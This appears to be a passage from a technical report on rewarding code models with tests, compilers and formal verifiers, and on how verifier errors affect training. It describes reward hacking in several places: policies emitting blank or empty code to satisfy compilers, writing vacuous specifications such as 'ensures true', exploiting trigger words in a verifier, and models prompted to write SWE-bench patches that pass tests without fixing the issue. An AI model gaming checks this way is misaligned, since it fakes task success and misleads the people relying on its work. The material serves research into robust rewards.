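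Some tests, called flaky tests, also pass or fail at random, often because they contact an outside service or depend on tiny rounding differences. If all eight programs in a group are correct but a flaky test fails one of them, GRPO gives that program an advantage of −2.65. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Fifty runs have about a 92% chance of exposing a test that fails 5% of the time, but only about a 40% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time.

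Scale is the other practical problem. In the first stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues used 300 problems per iteration with ten rollouts each, so each iteration needed 3,000 separate working copies of projects. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which describes another system for building such environments, reports that Docker, the usual container software, could handle only about 10 to 15 builds at once on an ordinary local set-up. The system's developers moved to Kubernetes, which distributes containers across many machines. Chen and colleagues gave every build its own virtual machine in Alibaba's cloud. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments in parallel.

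The model also needs a lot of computing power to write these attempts. RLEF's 70-billion-parameter run used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours, or roughly 46,000 GPU-hours. More than half of the GPUs generated attempts, and the rest updated the model.

### Tests written by models

Most contest organisers don't release their hidden tests, so anyone who trains on their problems needs substitutes. Language models can write test inputs directly, but these tend to be small, and a slow program can pass them. In one example from He and colleagues, the task is to compute the total length of the paths from every node in a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow. To make it time out, a test needs a large, deep tree, such as one long chain, which is too big for a model to write out directly.

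He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write programs that generate the inputs. Some produce random inputs within the allowed ranges, and others produce inputs for each possible kind of answer, so that a yes-or-no problem doesn't get only "no" cases. For the hardest tests, the model first describes several plausible but flawed solutions, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. Another generated program rejects invalid inputs.

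To get the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight human-written solutions on every input and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Using GPT-4o cost an average of $0.23 per problem. The tests in the resulting dataset, HardTests, accept far fewer wrong programs than those in older collections, especially on hard problems.

To see whether better tests improve training, HardTests trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice on about 5,000 problems. One run used its own tests and the other used tests from TACO, an older dataset. The table shows how many of 105 LiveCodeBench problems each model solved.

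| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt, the two trained models differ by fewer than three problems, which could easily be chance. With ten attempts, they differ by eight, which is stronger evidence that the tests matter.

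Models still had difficulty writing such tests in mid-2025. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that every model it evaluated struggled with harder faults and that the best were well behind human experts. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 52.2 on programs that give wrong answers and 21.2 on programs that run too long.

### Training the coder and the tester together

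Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write tests, but that requires a reward for tests. Rewarding every test that correct programs pass would encourage trivial tests, such as checking the same value, 2023, again and again.

In Wang and colleagues' system, CURE, one model writes both programs and tests. The system runs every program against every generated test and against a set of trusted tests, and treats a program as correct if it passes all the trusted ones. It then scores each generated test:

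- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose a group has two correct leap-year functions, four that check only for divisibility by 4, and two that always return false. A test that expects false for 1900 gets a reward of +4 because the four divisible-by-4 functions fail it. A test that wrongly expects true for 1900 gets −4, and a test that expects false for 2023 gets 0 because every function passes it.

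This formula estimates a quantity that Wang and colleagues call μ:

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

Here p is the probability that a generated test is correct, a is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If μ is above zero, correct programs will almost always pass more tests than wrong ones, given enough tests. The larger μ is, the fewer tests are needed.

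CURE trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on 4,500 problems. Their accuracy improved by 5.3% when they wrote one program per problem, and by 9.0% when they wrote several and used their own tests to choose between them. The method doesn't need reference solutions, but it needs trusted tests to decide which programs are correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the trained model's tests as the reward for another model, and its improvement was competitive with training on human-labelled tests.

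In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the tester in two stages. They call a test sound if the reference solution passes it. In the first stage, the tester gets a reward of 1 for a sound test that doesn't copy an example from the problem. In the second, it also receives a wrong program that the same model wrote recently, and gets a reward of 1 only if the test is sound and that program fails it. When the researchers started with the second reward, the model almost never received it, so they switched to it only once about 75% of the model's tests were sound. This took 40 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for a smaller one.

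Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score from 28.6% to 37.0% with one program per problem, and from 43.0% to 48.8% when the model wrote 32 programs and used its own tests to pick one. A comparison model that learned from a fixed set of similar examples scored 32.1% and 44.7% in the same two settings. Training the smaller model to write both programs and tests worked better than training it to do only one.

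Xu and colleagues still reward programs only for passing the dataset's own tests. They use the generated tests to train the tester and to help choose between finished programs. This is the cautious option, because if the generated tests also set the coder's reward, an incorrect test would penalise correct code. According to a summary in *RM -RF* (2026), a related method called UTRL does train the coder to pass the tester's tests, and a small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

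Another way to judge tests is by how much of a program they run, such as the share of its branches. A branch is one of the paths a program can take, such as the one for century years. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to write tests for correct programs. In the basic version of the reward, a test suite that crashes scores −2, one that expects a wrong result scores −1.5, and one that passes scores the share of branches it covers.

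With this reward, the model mostly tested ordinary cases and neglected unusual ones. Shi and colleagues replaced the share c with (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1), which rises slowly at first and steeply near full coverage. If α is 3, covering half the branches earns about 0.18, and covering 90% earns about 0.73. However, a test that runs a branch containing a bug may still pass.

### Rewarding similarity to the reference fix

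All these methods have to run code. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided this for repository tasks by comparing text instead. It gave the policy an issue and the relevant files, then used a standard Python function to score how closely the policy's change matched the reference fix, from 0 to 1. A badly formatted answer scored −1.

The main benefit is scale. Because this reward requires no containers or tests, almost any merged pull request can supply training data, and Wei and colleagues collected about 11 million before selecting suitable ones. It also helped that the reward gives partial credit. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, because the policy almost never reproduced a developer's change exactly.

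But text similarity is a poor guide to whether code works. Suppose the reference fix for the leap-year function is this line:

`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

If the policy writes 40 instead of 400, the line scores above 0.99, although it wrongly treats 2200 as a leap year. Calling Python's built-in leap-year function is correct but scores below 0.5. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage different but equivalent solutions.

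A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a similarity reward solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but it generated 500 candidate fixes per issue and used tests to help choose one. In a simpler comparison, each model received the right files and wrote one fix. The original Llama model solved 5.4%, and the model trained with the reward solved 34.8%. Much of this gain came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers had the right format, compared with 95.6% after training. A model trained on worked examples got the format right slightly more often and solved 29.6%. The difference of about five points between the two trained models is a better estimate of what the similarity reward added.

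*Satori-SWE* (2025) had less success with the same idea. Rewarding matching text reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. Scores from a learned reward model improved its performance but led to more syntax errors.

### An open training run

Golubev and colleagues published a full account of training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on repository tasks with test results as the reward. They took the tasks from SWE-rebench and removed those with flaky tests, unclear issues, very large changes, or tests that required guessing a particular name. This left 7,249 tasks, about a third of the collection.

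The original model often wrote commands in the wrong format. The researchers ran it ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests and trained the model to imitate them. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO that drops groups in which every attempt has the same reward, and added a penalty for taking too many steps. A second stage of reinforcement learning doubled the maximum number of steps and the amount of text the model could read.

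| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May 2025 | SWE-rebench, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The model also improved on the tasks in the two SWE-rebench columns, which were not in its training data. However, the second stage helped only on SWE-bench Verified, since the changes on the other two sets are within the margin of error. Other open runs improved by varying amounts. DeepSWE, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while the smaller SkyRL-Agent rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-Universe tasks, and it improved from about 32% to 42.0% on a version of SWE-bench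 with several programming languages.

Golubev and colleagues also describe problems during training. Some developers discard attempts that exceed the maximum length, to reduce noise. In this run, the model repeated itself endlessly in many of those attempts, so discarding them removed the penalty for repetition and could make it more common. Midway through training, a software update changed how the model sampled its tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered when the researchers restored the old settings.

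Because the all-or-nothing reward gave zero for both a wrong fix and no fix, the model had nothing to lose by submitting a fix that was unlikely to work. The researchers suggest training models to report their confidence, so that they can stop when they don't have a good solution.

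## Compilers, type checkers and proof checkers as rewards

Tests show what a program does on a few inputs, and someone has to write them first. Compilers, type checkers and linters need no preparation for each task because they examine the program's text without running it, but they show very little about whether the program does what someone wanted. A proof checker can show much more, though only if someone has stated the intended behaviour in formal logic.

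### What each check establishes

The table runs from the check that settles least about a program's behaviour to the one that settles most.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A mistake it catches in a leap-year function |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The text follows the grammar of the language | A missing bracket |
| Compiler | The program can be translated for a machine to run | In most compiled languages, a call to a function that doesn't exist |
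| Type checker | Each operation gets the kind of value it expects | Dividing a year that is still stored as text |
| Linter | The code has none of the patterns on a list of likely mistakes | A line that can never run |
| Proof checker | The program meets a written specification for every permitted input | A wrong answer for 1900 |

How much a compiler checks depends on the language. Python's compile step checks little more than grammar, while Rust's compiler also checks types and how long each piece of data stays in memory. *Generative Compilation* (2026), which feeds compiler errors to a model while it is still writing code, gives an example from a library that validates security certificates. Claude Opus 4.8 stored a reference to a temporary object that the program would discard too early. The compiler caught the error at line 4 of a 32-line function, and the model fixed it by giving the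 object a name, which kept it in memory.

None of the first four checks involves the rule for leap years. A function containing only `return true` parses, compiles and type-checks. A strict linter might warn that it never uses its input, but `return year > 0` avoids the warning and still returns true for every year since AD 1.

### CodeRL's four reward levels

In CodeRL, Le and colleagues combined the compiler with tests in one scale:

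- −1.0 if the program doesn't compile
- −0.6 if it compiles but crashes when the tests run
- −0.3 if it runs but fails at least one test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

The lower levels matter most early in training, when almost nothing passes. CodeT5, the model that CodeRL extends, scored 1.30% on the APPS exercises before any reinforcement learning, according to *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, at least 90% of groups of eight attempts would contain no passing program, and the model would learn nothing from those groups with a pass/fail reward.

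Suppose four of eight leap-year programs don't compile, two crash, and two run but fail a test. Their average reward is −0.725. GRPO gives the programs that don't compile an advantage of −0.93, the ones that crash +0.42, and the ones that run +1.44. The policy therefore learns to write programs that run, which it has to do before it can write correct ones.

The risk is that the two programs that run get the same +1.44 advantage even if both are just `return true`. Only a program that passes every test can push their advantage below zero, so the lower levels help only if they lead to some passing programs fairly soon. Once nearly every attempt compiles and runs, these levels no longer distinguish between attempts.

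Le and colleagues also trained a second network to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. They used the network's internal states to estimate how much each token contributed, so that the update could weight tokens differently.

### Higher compile rates without more correct code

Two early systems relied on the compiler far more heavily, because their tasks had no tests. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced COMPCODER, which completed Python functions whose last 25 tokens were missing. The reward was +1 if the result compiled and −1 if it didn't. Reinforcement learning alone raised the compile rate from 46.8% to 76.5%. The rest of the gain came from a small additional network, which learned to recognise code that compiles and helped choose between candidates.

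PPOCoder, a system by Shojaee and colleagues, used the same +1 and −1 rewards when a task had no tests. It also rewarded programs for matching the structure and data flow of a reference program.

The table compares compile rates with the nearest available measures of correctness. CodeBLEU is a similarity score that combines matching text, syntax and data flow.

| System and task | Compile rate, before and after | Similarity to the reference, before and after |
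|---|---|---|
| COMPCODER, completing Python | 46.8% → 94.5% | Edit similarity: 64.5 → 64.5 |
| PPOCoder, completing Python | 52.1% → 97.7% | Exact matches: 42.6% → 42.6% |
| PPOCoder, Java to Python | 60.6% → 92.1% | CodeBLEU: 76.0 → 76.7 |
| PPOCoder, Python to C | 70.8% → 95.8% | CodeBLEU: 56.8 → 52.2 |

The number of programs that compiled almost doubled in both completion tasks, but the models reproduced the original code no more often. Some of the additional programs that compiled may still have been correct, since a correct program can look quite different from the original. On APPS, where PPOCoder could also use tests, its score rose only from 1.30% to 1.74%.

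COMPCODER's developers also describe how a policy can exploit the compiler. A string of blank spaces compiles, and if the given part of a function already compiles, the policy can succeed by adding nothing. To prevent this, they counted blank answers as failures, set a minimum length and penalised the policy for moving too far from the original model. These measures kept the text realistic but couldn't make it correct. The developers acknowledged this and planned to use unit tests in later work.

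Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard problems, using one kind of reward at a time. The table shows how many HumanEval problems each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Syntax reward | Static-checking reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
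| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% | 49.4% | 67.7% | 59.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% | 66.5% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

Qwen2.5-Coder's gain from the syntax reward is only two of HumanEval's 164 problems. DiffuCoder got much worse with the same reward. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers suspect that DiffuCoder exploited a reward that was too easy to earn, but they didn't test this explanation.

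Static checking, which analyses code without running it but more deeply than a parser does, worked better than tests for three of the four models. Tests also roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. These results support using static checks, but the experiment favours them because a test reward is usually zero on hard problems. The gains are also small. On the harder LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder stayed between 28% and 30% with every reward.

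### The compiler as a first step

A policy that works on a whole project can satisfy a compiler in other ways besides writing blank spaces. It can empty a function that causes an error or delete the feature that needs the function. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, it can also declare values as `any`, which turns off most type checking for them.

For this reason, several systems from 2025 and 2026 run a stronger check only if the program compiles. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a translated program −1 if it doesn't compile or passes no tests, and otherwise the share of tests it passes. Compiling therefore earns nothing by itself, but an empty program may still earn something from the tests. In the earlier suite of ten leap-year tests, `return true` passes the two for 2000 and 2024 and would get 0.2.

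Hardware design needs a longer sequence of checks. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a description can behave correctly in simulation even though no tool can turn it into a physical circuit. *ChipSeek* (2025) first checks the syntax, then simulates the circuit on test cases, then checks that it can be built. Only a design that passes all three checks earns credit for power use, speed and area, measured against a reference design. A design that uses half the power of the reference, for example, scores 2 for power. *EARL* (2025), another Verilog system, checks the syntax, then whether the circuit has the right inputs and outputs, then its function.

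Compiler messages can also guide a model during a long task. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a reward for each step that depends partly on the change in the number of reported errors. If each error counts for one point, an edit that reduces the errors from five to two earns +3, and an edit that brings them back earns −3. The policy therefore can't gain points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code. The paper proposes using this in addition to the reward for finishing the task. On its own, it would reward deleting the code that contains the errors as much as fixing it.

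Restricting what a model can write next can also prevent type errors, without any reward. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) does this for TypeScript. The restriction more than halved compile errors and increased the share of correct programs, so at least some of the failed programs had been close to correct.

### What a proof adds

Formal verification checks a program against a specification written in logic. A precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition states what must be true of its output. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the leap-year function could start like this:

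`method IsLeap(year: int) returns (b: bool)`
`ensures b == (year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))`

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and without a precondition it applies to every whole number. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them all, the function is right for every year, including 4000, which even a suite of 400 tests could miss. Programs with loops usually also need invariants, which are facts that stay true on each pass through the loop and that the solver can use in its proof.

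Verus does a similar job for a subset of Rust. In Lean, the author does the solver's work by writing the proof step by step, and a small trusted program checks it. This is harder for models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports 2025 tests in which at least one model solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, compared with 44.3% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean. Current models are much stronger, but the difference explains why the thesis uses Dafny to train small models, which need some early successes to learn from.

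A verifier's solver sometimes fails to confirm a true statement but, if the tools work properly, never accepts a false one (Yan, Che and colleagues, *Re:Form*, 2025). A reward based on proofs can therefore have false negatives but no false positives relative to the specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses this property for self-play, in which a model writes new specifications and then tries to write Verus programs that meet them.

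The specification can still be wrong. If someone writes `ensures b == (year % 4 == 0)`, Dafny will prove the divisible-by-4 program correct for every year and reject the program that handles 1900 properly. With `ensures true`, which requires nothing of the result, `return true` will pass. Proving a program correct doesn't reveal either error. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that writes Lean proofs about programs, treats translating informal requirements into logic as a separate task.

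*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) measures three things separately: whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program has a proper specification, and whether that specification matches what people intended. In some programs from the paper's pipeline, the expected results appeared in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The verifier had confirmed, for instance, that the code would finish, but not that its results were right.

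### Training against a fixed specification

One solution is to give the policy a specification that it is not allowed to change. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to write programs and proofs. The policy can run the verifier, read its messages and revise its work over up to 20 turns.

A proof with one missing step fails just like a program that doesn't compile, so a pass/fail reward would often be zero for a whole group. The researchers instead score the share of proof obligations that the policy proves:

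Ω = Σ w · (N − e) / N, divided by Σ w

Each term covers one category of obligation, such as postconditions or safe use of arrays. N is the number of obligations in that category, e is the number that failed, and w is the category's weight. Suppose a task has two postconditions with weight 1 and four safety obligations with weight 0.5. If only one postcondition fails, Ω is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. The researchers count the obligations before the attempt, so the policy can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

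A separate audit then compares the specification with the original and looks for statements that tell the verifier to assume something without proof. Adding bonuses and penalties gives these scores:

- 2 to 3 for a complete proof of the original specification
- 0 to 1 for an honest partial proof
- −1 to 0 for a program that verifies only because the policy changed the specification
- −1.5 for submitting nothing
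- −2 or lower for a program that assumes what it should prove

Changing the leap-year postcondition to `ensures true` would therefore never earn more than keeping the postcondition and failing verification. The share of held-out Dafny programs that the model could write and verify rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass/fail reward with the same settings. Without a second model that filled in missing proofs, the share was 88.7%.

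The researchers also used tasks built from real issues in Python projects. Since the projects have no formal specifications, the proofs for these tasks concern a separate Python program that captures the required behaviour, and the project's own code can still contain mistakes. After training, the model verified all of the held-out programs, but when it also had to fix the real project, its changes passed the project's hidden tests in 72.5% of cases, up from 59.6%.

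*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) narrows this gap by translating Rust programs into Lean automatically. It keeps a translation only if the Rust program passes every test and the Lean version gives the same outputs. It also filters out trivial or empty statements before giving the rest to a model to prove.

### When the model writes the specification

Most existing code has no formal specification, so some researchers train models to write one for a finished program. This lets the model control what it has to prove. Yan and colleagues first rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for specifications that compiled and that Dafny could verify. The model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove, so the share of specifications that verified rose substantially while the share at least as strong as the reference specification kept falling.

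The remedy was an additional reward for specifications that Dafny could prove to be at least as strong as the reference. The new precondition had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and the new postcondition had to imply the reference's postcondition. This stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate.

But a reference can itself be weak, and the reward stops distinguishing between specifications once they match it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference with a collection of wrong answers. Their system runs the finished program on various inputs and has a language model change the outputs to plausible but incorrect ones. A good specification should reject all of these pairs. The reward has four parts:

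1. 0.05 if the answer contains usable Dafny code
2. 0.15 more if the code compiles
3. 0.30 more if it verifies
4. up to 0.50 more for the share of wrong answers that the specification rejects

Suppose the finished program is a correct leap-year function, and the wrong answers are true for 1900, false for 2000, true for 2023 and false for 2024. The program verifies against all the specifications below.

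| Specification | Wrong answers rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 0 of 4 | 0.50 before the safeguard below |
| If the result is true, the year is divisible by 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| If the result is true, the year meets the full Gregorian rule | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The result is true exactly when the year meets the full rule | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

A serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would get 0.20, less than half of what `ensures true` would get. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to obviously empty specifications, including `requires false`, a precondition that no input can meet, so the program never has to do anything. They also give zero if the policy changes the program or adds an unproved assumption.

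One example is a method that searches a list for a name. The dataset's reference specification covered only the case where the method reports a match, and rejected two of eight wrong answers. A model trained against reference specifications wrote one that rejected five, which already earned the full reward. The model trained with SpecRL continued to improve, and its specification rejected all eight.

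The table shows the results for 7-billion-parameter models on 232 longer programs that were not in the training data, with one attempt each.

| Training | Compiles | Verifies | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67.0% | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reference | 78.0% | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| SpecRL | 78.5% | 10.4% | 24.3% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning produced almost the same compile rate, so the compile rate doesn't show the difference between them. Most of the code that compiled failed to verify. In an experiment with a smaller model, the researchers removed the reward for verifying. The model then rejected more wrong answers than ever, but fewer of its programs verified than before reinforcement learning, because it wrote strong claims that weren't true of the code.

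SpecRL uses the finished program to decide which answers are wrong, so its specifications describe what the code does, including its bugs. If a leap-year program checks only for divisibility by 4, it returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. SpecRL would then treat the correct answer, false, as wrong and reward a specification for rejecting it.

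## How often tests accept wrong code and reject right code

The leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes both tests in the original suite but gets 1900 wrong. This is a false positive, where the verifier accepts a wrong program. A verifier can also produce a false negative by rejecting a correct program. If the tests call a function named `is_leap_year` but the request never mentioned that name, a correct function called `leap` will fail. Audits have found both kinds of error in the tasks that developers use to train and evaluate coding models. The harm from these errors depends partly on how common they are, but more on whether the policy can learn to produce them.

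### Why a few tests can't pin down a program

A test checks the output for one input and does not check any other input. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function needs 400 yes-or-no answers. Tests on two different years fix two of those answers and leave 2^398 ways to fill in the rest, only one of which is right. Each test on a new year halves that number, so a hundred tests would still leave 2^300 possibilities.

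No model would write the vast majority of these functions. In practice, a suite only needs to separate correct programs from incorrect ones among those the policy is likely to write. Random tests do this badly. The divisible-by-4 rule is wrong for only three years in each 400-year cycle, such as 2100, 2200 and 2300, and a hundred tests on randomly chosen years would miss all three about 47% of the time. A single test for 1900 always catches the mistake, but the person writing the tests has to think of including it.

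Larger test suites catch more wrong code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an effort that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, after which models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

### Automatic repair before language models

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem years before anyone trained language models on test results. Their "generate-and-validate" systems produced many candidate changes to a faulty program and accepted those that gave correct outputs on a test suite. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches reported for three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not produce the correct outputs on the test suite and had been accepted because the software that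 evaluated them contained errors. The overwhelming majority of the patches were not correct repairs.

Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It generated at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems, and at least as many that passed the tests. Deleting a feature often removes the symptom that a test checks for, so passing the suite was weak evidence that a patch had fixed the cause of the bug.

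GenProg and its successors searched for patches but did not learn from them. In RLVR, when a wrong program passes the tests, training also makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

### How errors weaken the reward

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong program with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. Let c be 1 if a program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong program earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

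E[r] = a + (1 − a − b)c

If tests accept 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, a wrong program earns an average reward of 0.2 and a correct one earns 0.9. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

The constant a does not affect training, because the trainer subtracts the group's average reward. In a group with two correct and six wrong leap-year functions, the average reward is 0.25 with a perfect verifier and 0.375 with the faulty one.

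| Program | Reward minus average, perfect verifier | Reward minus average, faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.75 | +0.525 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.175 |

Both values shrink to exactly 70% of their size. On average, the faulty verifier would accept three programs in such a group, 1.2 of them wrong. Wrong programs would therefore receive two-fifths of the reward, but the average update would still favour the correct ones.

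Statisticians call 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its role in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. If p is the share of wrong programs that the policy writes for a prompt, then in their simplified model it changes at this rate:

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the policy gradually stops producing wrong programs. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong programs come to dominate its output. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

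Two verifiers with the same J can still lead to different training results. In the same experiments, Gupta and Joshi report that a J of 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Training without verifier errors gave 20.8.

GRPO's division by σ is a likely reason. Suppose nine out of ten programs are wrong, the false positive rate a is 0.1, and the false negative rate b is 0.6. The expected advantage of a correct program is then 0.89 higher than that of a wrong one. Swapping the two error rates reduces the difference to 0.62, because frequent false positives increase σ. Once most programs are correct, frequent false negatives increase σ instead.

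### Random errors

The formula assumes that errors don't depend on what a program contains. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this case on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. They redrew these errors each time a problem came up in training.

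Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance on the validation problems by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. The estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the true one, or 40% of it when q is 0.3. Errors that hit single programs did more damage, even at a rate of 10%:

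| What each error reversed | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 |
| One result for one program | 0.854 |

Groups in which every attempt fails help explain the difference. If an error reverses all the results for such a group, every program gets the same reward and the policy still learns nothing. If it reverses the results for just one program, GRPO gives that wrong program an advantage of +2.65. The last two rows are based on only two runs each, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

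Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a benchmark when rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A fixed test suite repeats the same errors rather than making them at random. The two leap-year tests always accept the divisible-by-4 program. Suppose 10% of the policy's programs are correct, 10% use the divisible-by-4 rule, and 80% fail the tests. The verifier then accepts one-ninth of the wrong programs, so a is about 0.11, b is 0 and J is 0.89. According to the formula, the policy should learn almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

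But the correct program and the divisible-by-4 program always earn the same reward, so training makes both more common and the other programs rarer. Once the others have disappeared, about half of the programs the policy writes are wrong, and all of them pass. By then a has risen to 1 and J has fallen to 0, and learning stops. An error rate measured before training would not have revealed this problem.

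Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a verifier for sums of decimal numbers. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with "Certainly!" but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

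To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They score the model's outputs with an accurate verifier, calculate the usual advantages, and average them over the outputs that contain the trigger. A positive value means those outputs are better than average. When the value was positive, the model's true accuracy tended to stop improving too early but did not collapse. Triggers with a negative value led to collapse if they were common at the start. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly faded away, because the model learned correct answers faster than it found the trigger.

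False negatives that followed a pattern were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Similarly, a coding model could learn to call its function `is_leap_year` if the tests always required that name, but not if every task required a different name it couldn't guess.

### Wrong fixes that pass

The balance of these errors in real training tasks is a matter for measurement. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for false positives in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using one model to attack the tests and another to check the results:

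1. Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three changes that would pass the tests without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own software tested the changes in which the model had expressed high confidence.
3. Rajan compared each passing change with the reference fix and set aside those with the same text.
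4. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared its results with those of the reference fix.

The tests accepted 25 of 127 changes, spread across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every accepted change was the reference fix itself. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, the tests accepted a change that behaved differently from the reference fix. In one task from the web framework Django, the code had to return the contents of any block of binary data. The accepted change always returned the word "memoryview", which was the content of the block in the test.

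Rajan repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three more times without showing it the reference fix. The table gives the averages for those runs.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a change with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
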